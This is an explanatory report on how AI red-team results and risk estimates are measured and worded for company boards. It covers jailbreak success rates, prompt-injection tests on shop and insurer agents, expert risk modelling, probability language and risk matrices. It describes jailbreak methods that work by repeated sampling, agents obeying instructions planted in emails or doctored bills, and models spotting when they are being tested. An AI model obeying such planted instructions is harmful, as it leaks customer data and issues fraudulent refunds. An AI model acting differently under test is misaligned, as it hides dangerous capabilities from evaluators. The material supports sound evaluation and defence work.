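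When the attacker is an AI model, the time it can spend on an attack depends on its computing budget. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues discuss, performance rose by up to 59% when testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten runs may therefore succeed for a criminal with a larger budget.

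The agent may also have different tools in real use. If the shop's test version could issue refunds but not change delivery addresses, the 2% does not cover fraud that needs a new address. The setting can matter a lot. For Opus 4.6, the success rate on the first attempt was zero in the coding environment and 17.8% on the graphical interface.

The shop's calculation multiplies by 25% because the payment check was off during the test. If the check had been on, the 2% would already include its effect, and multiplying again would make the expected loss four times too small. A test with every safeguard on is closer to what customers face, but it can't show which safeguard prevented a failure or what would happen if one broke. The red team should test with the safeguards on and with them off if it can.

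Finally, the model may behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Confidence intervals do not correct for this. The red team can make its emails and customer records look like the shop's real ones and check whether this changes the agent's behaviour. The company deploying the model may also want to ask its supplier whether the model showed signs of recognising tests, because the supplier can examine the model in ways a customer cannot.

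### Comparing rates from different tests

Suppose the furniture shop is choosing between two suppliers, one advertising an attack success rate of 3% and the other 9%. The shop may not be able to tell from these figures which is safer.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing such rates. The tests must be meant to measure the same thing, and each must measure it accurately. The researchers, all from Microsoft, found well-known studies that did not meet one or the other. Most of their examples involve jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse.

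The first condition often fails because the tests count success differently. One study reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. The testers took one response to each harmful request for the older method, but for the new one they generated 392 (8 samples at each of 49 settings) and selected the one most likely to count as a success. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better.

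Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works. They sent each harmful request to a small Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak, and for 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method scored 88%. The two studies used different judges to decide what counted as a success, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the sophisticated methods may have added little to what repetition alone achieves.

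Tests fail the second condition when the requests aren't harmful or when the judge makes mistakes. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers considered only one of its ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the others would look unsafe even though it was being helpful.

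The judge is often another AI model, and its errors can make equally safe systems look different. In a constructed example, two systems each give a harmful response half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes more false accusations against one system and misses more harmful responses from the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The expected result is:

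*measured rate = true rate × share of real successes the judge catches + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts as successes*

When the true success rate is low, the judge's false positives can outnumber the real successes. If the true rate is 2% and the judge catches every success but wrongly counts 3% of the failures as successes, the test will report about 5%. The furniture shop avoids this problem because its payment records show whether the agent issued a refund. Testers should, where possible, define success as something that software or a ledger records.

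These criticisms apply when somebody compares two attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked. A single successful attack still proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

Suppliers' own documents also make it hard to compare their models. VentureBeat compared how four developers reported prompt injection tests in 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, from May, covered four kinds of use and gave results for one attempt and for many. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April, gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a public set of 97 tasks. A developer that reports results only for first attempts will usually seem safer than one that reports results for a hundred attempts. The furniture shop would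 do better to run its own 300 emails against both suppliers' models, with the same tools, safeguards and number of attempts, and check the payment records.

### Catastrophic harms with no record of losses

The furniture shop can look up what a wrongful refund costs, but an AI developer has no such figure for the yearly damage from cyberattacks that its newest model makes easier. Some of the harms its board must consider, such as an engineered pandemic, have never happened. Several groups have tried to quantify such harms by asking experts.

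The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often attacks start, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a success does, much as the furniture shop did. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider risk, such as ransomware attacks on small companies.
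2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of getting through each stage of the attack, and the damage.
3. Estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose an indicator of what AI models can do, such as the hardest task they can solve on a cybersecurity benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model at that level.
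6. Combine the experts' ranges in a simulation, as FAIR does.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and revise them. Because this takes weeks, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts for all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

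In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. But the estimates behind this result differed widely. In the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model assessed, the experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which tended to be narrower than the baseline's. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

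#### The objection of false precision

Critics object to these models, as they do to FAIR, because readers may mistake guesses for measurements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives more specific criticisms. Murray is a co-author, so some of the criticism comes from within the field.

The participants doubted that more detailed risk models are better when the data are poor, because the detail can create "a false sense of accuracy". Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others. For an attack with five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3% if the stages are independent, but it could be as high as 50% if they all depend on the same skill. SaferAI reduces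 this problem by asking for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before, but it doesn't model the likelihood that easier attacks attract more attackers.

Nobody can check the totals against real events either. An insurer can compare its flood model with records of floods, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI misuse, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would create one. The models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include, so their totals may be lower bounds. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, enormous losses account for most of the harm, which is a serious gap for a board concerned with catastrophe. They recommend modelling those risks separately.

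Experts have biases too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI paper, warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, famous failure. Averaging their answers can also hide disagreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

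#### The case for using numbers anyway

Murray and colleagues reply, much as FAIR's defenders do, that people can dispute written numbers and check them against events. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, somebody has to revise it, whereas someone could defend a prediction of "significantly more" damage after almost any outcome. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants. But engineers understand a reactor's parts far better than anyone understands an AI model, so this precedent is a better reason to ask experts than to trust the total risk calculated from their estimates.

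Jackson and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which analysts build several simple models on different assumptions, aim for estimates within a factor of ten, and look for conclusions that hold across the models. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but both imply that vetting customers would prevent more harm than a better filter. A board could fund the vetting on that basis, but it could not use either estimate to show that the remaining risk was within its appetite.

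Anterola and colleagues estimated the extra damage from a model that can carry out a whole network attack by itself. They started from a figure of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of their other inputs are illustrative guesses. Across that range, releasing such a model to the general public would add more than $1 billion in expected damage a year. Whether releasing it only to vetted customers would be acceptable depended on the guesses. A board could reasonably rely on the first result if it accepts the other assumptions, but for the second it would need evidence of how well the vetting works.

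They also propose a trigger for stronger safeguards that doesn't depend on the damage estimate. It applies when a model's rate of completing the simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the exact interval is above zero. They intended this to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but the lower end of that interval is above zero after even one success. The rule may still be sensible, since no model tested before 2026 had completed the attack, but a board should know before adopting it that one completed run would be enough.

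For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold, and used their method only to identify what evidence was missing. A developer's testers can do the same in a board paper by leaving out the damage estimate, listing the evidence they lack, and asking for the money to collect it.

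## Saying how likely a harm is and how sure the testers are

A tester with a sensible estimate can still mislead a board by wording it badly. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this since the 1950s, because their analysts also write for busy people about things that nobody can check directly.

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent gave the example of an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer can report as fact that there is an airfield at a certain spot. Calling it "almost certainly" a military airfield is a judgement about something that is already true or false. Predicting that the country will lengthen the runway goes further, because its government may not have decided yet.

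An AI board paper mixes facts, judgements and forecasts. One fact is that the travel insurer's agent followed the instructions in the doctored hospital bill 14 times in 200. The claim that a model can exploit business software without expert help is a judgement, and the claim that a fraud gang will use it to do so is a forecast. The paper needs to say how likely the judgement and the forecast are to be right.

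### Words for probability

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

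Later surveys found the same problem. Wark found in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that intelligence staff broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed about much else. In a 1970s test, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports gave widely varying percentages for most phrases. Juanchich (2020) notes that some members of the public take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance.

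Publishing definitions doesn't solve this by itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, defines "very likely" as a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and give the probability they thought the scientists intended. One group saw only the words, another could open the table of definitions with a click, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

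Among the volunteers who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". The table of definitions helped only a little. Printing the range beside the word lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17% and cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. The researchers had reworded four sentences into awkward negatives, such as "unlikely that future tropical cyclones… will not become more intense", which may partly explain why volunteers misread the low terms.

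A larger 2014 study suggests that most of the problem is real. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries read similar sentences in 17 languages, and most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average. Verma, Howgego and Padma report for SciDev.Net that 27% of readers understood the words as the IPCC intended, rising to 40% when the sentences included numbers.

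A tester should therefore print the number every time the word appears, rather than rely on a glossary at the back. Even then, 60% of readers in the larger study gave answers that didn't match the printed definition. Budescu suggested that people's opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers. A director who already believes the product is safe may discount a printed 30% in the same way.

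People who misread a word in different ways have no reason to complain, because each of them thinks the meaning is clear. Kent's colleagues had not objected. N. H. Ravindranath, one of the IPCC's authors, saw no need to change because policymakers from 195 countries had attended a report's launch and none had seriously objected to the wording, but that does not show they all understood it the same way.

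Budescu and colleagues also warn that a vaguely described event can cause as much confusion as a vague probability. Readers might disagree, for example, about what counts as a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents. "Serious misuse" would cause the same trouble in an AI paper, so the tester should say what would have to happen, to whom, and on what scale.

### The American intelligence standard

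Kent tried to give each phrase for likelihood fixed odds. Kent first assigned numbers to 11 phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Kent then started with the odds and needed only five phrases, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). Some colleagues laughed at the idea, and Kent gave up on having a chart of the phrases and their odds printed in every estimate.

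American agencies now have a rule much like it. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts call ICD 203, requires them to take words for likelihood from a fixed list. Its ranges differ from the IPCC's, even where the words are the same:

| Term in ICD 203 | Range in ICD 203 | IPCC's range for the same or nearest term |
|---|---|---|
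| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Under 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Under 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 33–66% ("about as likely as not") |
| Likely | 55–80% | Over 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Over 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Over 99% ("virtually certain") |

A company that borrows one of these scales has to say which one. Neither scale includes "very low" or "low", which Anthropic uses in its risk reports. ICD 203's list also goes no lower than 1%, which is a serious limit for an AI developer. It has no term for a 1 in 200 chance of a mass-casualty attack in a year or for a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, though the two are very different.

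#### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement. A 2% success rate from 5,000 varied attacks, for example, justifies more confidence than 2% from 50. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. This rule helps because a hurried reader of "We have high confidence that a leak is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and "leak".

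A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, released in 2024, traces the rule that separates likelihood from confidence to senior officials' complaints that they could not follow assessments that combined the two. According to the paper, the rule did not end the confusion because ICD 203 never defines high, moderate or low confidence. Agencies used different criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper is a critique from inside the intelligence agencies, not an experiment, but an AI company that adopts three undefined levels should expect the same result.

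The paper also gives an example of a pairing that makes no sense, in which analysts say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then admit to low confidence. Weak evidence cannot support an estimate so close to certainty. If a board paper says there is almost no chance of a leak but that confidence is low, directors should ask why the estimate isn't nearer the middle.

Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes combining likelihood and confidence into one probability. The analyst starts from how often the event has happened in comparable cases (the base rate) and moves away from that figure only as far as confidence in the case-specific evidence allows. For example, if 2 in 100 similar insurers had leaked files through an AI agent last year and the red team put the chance at 20% on thin evidence, the final estimate would stay close to 2%.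 Directors would get one number instead of two statements, but the method depends on having comparable cases, which new kinds of AI failure usually lack. The board also could not tell from a single number whether more testing could change it. For AI findings, it is better to report likelihood and confidence separately.

### Counting people instead of quoting percentages

Suppose an AI developer has a filter that flags users who seem to want help with a cyberattack. A board paper reports that 0.01% of users want such help, that the filter catches 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A director asks how likely a flagged user is to want such help. The answer is less than 1%, though the 90% figure could lead the director to expect a much higher number.

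The calculation is easier to follow as a count of people:

1. Out of 100,000 users, 10 want help with an attack.
2. The filter flags 9 of those 10.
3. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless users.
4. Of the 1,009 users it flags, 9 are attackers.

The same result in percentages needs Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

*chance that a flagged user is an attacker = (0.01% × 90%) ÷ (0.01% × 90% + 99.99% × 1%) ≈ 0.9%*

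The count makes it easier for the board to choose between automatic bans and staff review. Automatically banning every flagged user would stop 9 attackers and miss one, but it would also ban about 1,000 harmless customers. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take staff about 168 hours. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless users, staff would have 109 accounts to check.

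Counts like these are called natural frequencies. They start with one group of people and show how many are in each part of it. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested them in 1995 on 60 students, giving each 15 problems of this kind. Depending on how much information the problem gave, the students reasoned correctly 46% to 50% of the time with natural frequencies and 16% to 28% of the time with percentages. In 1998 the same researchers gave medical problems to 48 doctors, who got 46% right with natural frequencies and 10% with percentages.

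The gains look smaller across the field. When McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of 35 papers in 2017, people on average answered correctly about 24% of the time with natural frequencies and 4% with percentages. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of answers were wrong, so a tester should state the answer, "9 of the 1,009 flagged users", and not expect directors to work it out from the inputs.

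The denominator should also stay the same throughout the paper. In a small experiment in Japan, published in 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi found that students rated a disease as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Readers could make the same mistake if a paper reports one failure per 200 attempts on one page and 40 per 10,000 on the next.

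### Relative changes, gains and losses

"The new filter cuts successful attacks by half" describes a relative change. The absolute change could be a fall from 200 to 100 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, or from 2 to 1. A board might reasonably pay for the filter in the first case but not in the second.

The way a result is expressed can sway people whose job is close to a director's. In 1995 Fahey, Griffiths and Peters sent a questionnaire to 182 executive and non-executive members of English health authorities, the bodies that decided which treatments to fund, and 140 replied. The questionnaire described the same breast-screening result in four ways, presented as four programmes: a 34% cut in deaths from breast cancer, a cut of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate, a rise from 99.82% to 99.88% in the share of women who did not die of the disease, and 1,592 women screened to prevent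 one death. The members were most willing to fund the programme with the 34% reduction, and only three respondents reported noticing that the four were the same.

When AI developers report uplift, which is how much a model improves somebody's chance of doing harm, they should give the chance before and after, with the same denominator, so that directors can see both the relative and the absolute change. For example, if a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, the chance might have risen from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, or from 200 in 1,000 to 400 in 1,000.

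Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses can also change a decision. In 1982 McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients survived, and others read how many died. Surgery carried a risk of immediate death, while radiation had worse long-term results. Of those who read the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the death figures. The wording affected doctors about as much as patients.

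Directors will probably find "the filter stops 995 of every 1,000 hostile emails" more reassuring than "the filter lets 5 of every 1,000 through". The paper can give both numbers in one sentence.

Words for probability also affect how serious a risk sounds. Kent pointed out that a 30% chance of something important is "highly significant", but that calling it "improbable" suggests the reader can ignore it. An insurer that followed ICD 203 exactly would describe a 30% chance of leaking medical records as "unlikely". That description would be correct, but the report should give the number first.

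### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Testers may worry that giving a wide range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text that contained a number, such as an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the number. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 without mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically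 significant. Trust in the people who produced the number fell only with the vague sentence.

Across the four online experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, but the vague sentence reduced it more than three times as much. The BBC readers saw a real news story about unemployment, and adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline figure of 3.9% had no measurable effect on their trust.

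In the third experiment, giving a range didn't significantly reduce trust when the best estimate came with it, but it did when the range stood alone. "2% (range 0.9% to 4.3%)" is therefore safer than "between 0.9% and 4.3%". Putting "estimated" or "around" before a number didn't make readers think it was less certain. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range's width made little difference to how uncertain the number seemed, probably because readers had nothing to compare it with. A tester should therefore say whether the range is wide enough to affect the decision, for example because its upper end is above the board's limit.

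Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

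A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, is more relevant to boards because it included a forecast. Participants read that about 591 people a day were expected to die in the coming week, and some also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Even this wide range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. However, Kerr and colleagues mention another COVID-19 study in which a range around predicted deaths reduced people's trust in scientists. They also never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, so testers should admit it because doing so is accurate, not because they expect to be trusted more.

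All these experiments dealt with uncertainty about a number. None tested what happens when an author says the evidence itself is poor, as a tester does by writing "our confidence is low". Van der Bles and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### When nobody knows the number

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought fixed odds were a mistake. One objected, much as FAIR's critics do, that Kent was giving language "a bogus precision". The objection is stronger for AI catastrophes than for most of the subjects Kent wrote about. Analysts in 1951 could study earlier invasions, whereas a figure of 0.3% a year for an AI-assisted pandemic may reflect little more than the temperament of whoever supplied it.

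The reply, as with FAIR, is that a word such as "remote" or an amber square on a risk grid hides the same guess. There is also some evidence that verbal scales lose useful information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them to match common verbal scales, including the one for American intelligence analysts. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate. However, forecasters could check their answers to these questions within months or a few years, and the result may not hold for harms without precedent.

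Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numerical probabilities make decision-makers reckless. In their experiments, national security professionals who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who read them in words, and more willing to wait for further information. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those with the worst judgement. The danger may therefore come more from writing numerical estimates than from reading them. An AI company could reduce it by having several testers make separate estimates before comparing them, and by scoring their past forecasts.

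Kent also allowed for cases in which the evidence doesn't support any odds. The analyst should then write that the event is "possible", without a modifier such as "remotely" or "seriously". Kent reserved the word for important events, because readers who see it on every page will stop planning for any of them. "Possible" is the right word for the biological risks for which Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

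Sometimes a decision-maker insists on a figure anyway. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how another country might divide nuclear material among weapons, before the country had the material or had built the weapons. The analysts called the figures assumptions for planning, not estimates, and printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the text. People also copy numbers from board papers into slides and minutes, so the caveat should be in the same sentence or table cell as the number.

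### How far the results apply to directors

None of these experiments gave an AI risk paper to company directors. The results on words are the most likely to apply to them, because the intelligence staff and NATO officers disagreed about the same kinds of phrases as the students and the public. Experiments with experienced people, including health authority members and doctors, also support the results on relative changes and on gains and losses. The doctors' scores suggest that natural frequencies would help directors too, though most directors may still not do the calculation correctly in a meeting.

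The findings on trust are harder to apply. A member of the public who briefly reads an anonymous statistic has no history with its author, whereas a director may have listened to the head of testing for years, can ask questions, and may have a launch date to protect. If a tester's last three forecasts were wrong, directors will probably react to that tester's next range differently from how the public reacts to a range on a news website. A range is still a reasonable choice over a vague caveat, because it gives directors more information and in most of these studies reduced trust little or not at all. A company can also test a draft by asking a few directors what they understood from it.

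### A wording scheme for AI findings

A risk statement for a board needs an event, a period, a likelihood, a level of confidence and a note of what would change the judgement. ICD 203 covers most of this by telling analysts to address likelihood and timing, explain the basis for their uncertainty, state the assumptions a judgement depends on, and identify signs that would alter it.

Since ICD 203 does not define its confidence levels, the company has to write its own definitions. These are one possibility:

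| Confidence | What the testers must have |
|---|---|
| High | They measured every input that could change the decision, on the system as customers will use it, and somebody outside the team repeated the main test. |
| Moderate | They measured the most important input on that system, but others that could change the decision are estimates. |
| Low | The most important input is a guess, or comes from a different system or from too few attempts. |

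The travel insurer's board has to decide whether the claims agent may keep sending attachments. With the mail filter and the clerk in place, 1 attack in 200 got files out. A poor paper might tell the directors that there is "a real possibility of data loss, although controls are robust". Suppose instead that the fraud team expects about 80 such attacks a year. If every attack has the same chance of success, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^80, or about 33%. The 95% interval for a result of 1 in 200 runs from about 0.1% to 2.8%, so the chance of a leak could be anywhere from about 7% to 90%. The paper could then say:

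| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Someone outside the company uses a doctored document to make the claims agent send out at least one customer's file. |
| Period | The 12 months from 1 April, if the agent keeps attachments and the filter and clerk stay in place. |
| Likelihood | About 33 in 100 (range 7 to 90 in 100, from the test result alone). |
| Confidence | Low. The test produced only one leak, and the figure of 80 attacks a year is the fraud team's guess. |
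| What would change this | If 1,000 further attacks with newly written bills caused no leak, the likelihood would fall to about 6 in 100. If investigators found that the company receives 200 doctored bills a year, it would rise to about 63 in 100. |

The range is very wide, and the poor version doesn't show that. Directors who see it can remove attachments now or pay for the extra tests before they decide. ICD 203's range for "unlikely" includes 33%, but the table leaves the word out because it would make a one-in-three chance of leaking medical records sound minor.

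The scheme also works when an AI developer's testers cannot give a number. They might write, "It is possible that a customer will use this model to help make a biological weapon in the next 12 months. We have no basis for estimating the odds." They would then use the confidence line to explain what evidence is missing, and the last line to list results that would justify a stronger statement, such as a supervised trial in which novices with the model completed steps that novices without it could not.

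The next paper on the same risk should use the same event and the same length of time, so that directors can compare the two estimates. ICD 203 asks analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning changed a judgement. If the insurer's figure fell from 33 to 6 in 100, the board should hear whether the red team ran more tests, the fraud team revised its guess, or the supplier replaced the model.

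## Where severity ratings mislead

A tester might need half a day to write a five-part statement like the one about the claims agent. The insurer's red team has 46 findings, and a large software company may have thousands, so most findings get only a severity rating. These ratings exist to sort findings for engineers, and a rough order is good enough for that, because a wrong rating usually delays one repair by a week.

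Directors see perhaps ten severity labels, rarely read the findings behind them, and may take "medium" as permission to launch. So a wrong label can do far more damage in a board report than in the engineers' queue.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and harm along the other. Staff put each risk in a cell, and the board uses the cell's colour (usually green, amber or red) to judge how much to worry.

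Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks get the same rating. If the lowest probability band runs from 0 to 0.33, it includes both a 30% chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

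A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the insurer scores probability and harm from 0 to 1, cuts both scales at 0.33 and 0.67, and uses a common colouring, in which a cell is red if one score is high and the other is at least medium:

| Risk | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm | Common colouring | Cox's colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks a few claims files | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.24 | Red | Amber |
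| The agent leaks the whole claims database | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Amber | Green |

The second risk is larger, but the board would deal with the first one first.

The last column shows the result of Cox's attempt at a better colouring. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's three conditions. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small rise in probability and harm must not take a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the red and green ends. The common colouring fails the second condition, because a risk with probability 0.66 and harm 0.32 is green, but adding 0.02 to each score makes it red.

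Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions. The cell where both scores are high is red, every cell where either score is low is green, and the other three cells are amber. This colouring still puts the insurer's two risks in the wrong order. No colouring can eliminate such errors, because risks of equal size lie along a curve and the cells have straight edges.

Cox's colouring is also awkward for AI developers because any harm in the lowest probability band is green, even an engineered pandemic. A finer grid makes the green strip narrower but doesn't remove it.

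#### When a matrix is worse than guessing

Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when the more likely risks are also the less harmful ones. For example, a two-by-two matrix cut at 0.5 rates a risk "low" if its probability and harm scores are both below 0.5, and "medium" if one is above. Suppose the two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.6 and harm 0.15 is rated medium, and its expected harm (probability times harm) is 0.09. A risk with probability 0.4 and harm 0.35 is rated low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Every medium risk on such a list has a lower expected harm than every low one, so a board that dealt with the medium risks first would have the two groups in the wrong order.

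In many real lists of risks, the more frequent failures tend to be less severe, though the pattern is rarely exact. For example, an AI agent may give a customer the wrong opening hours every day and leak a database once in ten years.

#### The case for matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends risk matrices as a way to run a workshop. Talbot argues that they start a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating, keep participants focused, make the ranking somewhat more consistent and draw attention to the biggest risks. Talbot accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings. In a reply to Cox's paper, Talbot agrees that people should use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements behind them, but objects that the paper's example defines harm poorly.

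Better definitions help with one of Cox's complaints, that two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. In a comment on the Eight to Late article, Glen Alleman described a crewed spaceflight programme that defines each of five levels of probability and harm in specific engineering terms. An insurer could define "high harm" as the loss of more than 1,000 customers' medical records. Such definitions make raters more consistent, but they don't change the geometry, so the two leaks in the table would still be in the wrong order.

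The problems are common outside AI too. A review in JPT, an oil industry magazine, examined 30 papers that recommended risk matrices as best practice. It lists known flaws, including that very different risks can get the same rating, raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and decisions about which risks to accept are inconsistent. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

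Krisper's advice suits the furniture shop, which can count refunds, but it is harder to follow for an AI catastrophe with no record of losses. Talbot's defence is also limited, because the discussion benefits the people in the workshop, while directors see only the finished grid. A company can therefore keep the matrix for the workshop and send the board the probability and harm behind each important square, as ranges if necessary.

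### What CVSS measures

The best-known ratings for software flaws come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. Four questions concern the attack: where the attacker must be, how difficult the conditions are, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, and the last three cover the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data or systems. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical".

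None of the eight questions is about how likely an attack is, or what the flawed system does for the company that runs it. FIRST states that CVSS measures severity and nobody should use it to measure risk. Optional scores adjust for local conditions and changes over time, but the number in a public database is normally the base score. A flaw in a test server and the same flaw in the insurer's payment system have the same base score.

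#### The same flaw, different scores

Analysts also score the same flaw differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. Of those who scored a Chrome flaw that attackers could exploit through a malicious web page, about 70% said the attack came over the network, as the official guidance says, and 30% said it was local. For an Adobe Acrobat flaw that a malicious PDF could trigger, about 60% correctly chose local and 40% chose network.

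That one answer can change the label. If a flaw needs no action by a user and does maximum damage on all three counts, the version 3.1 formula gives 9.8 (critical) for a network attack and 8.4 (high) for a local one.

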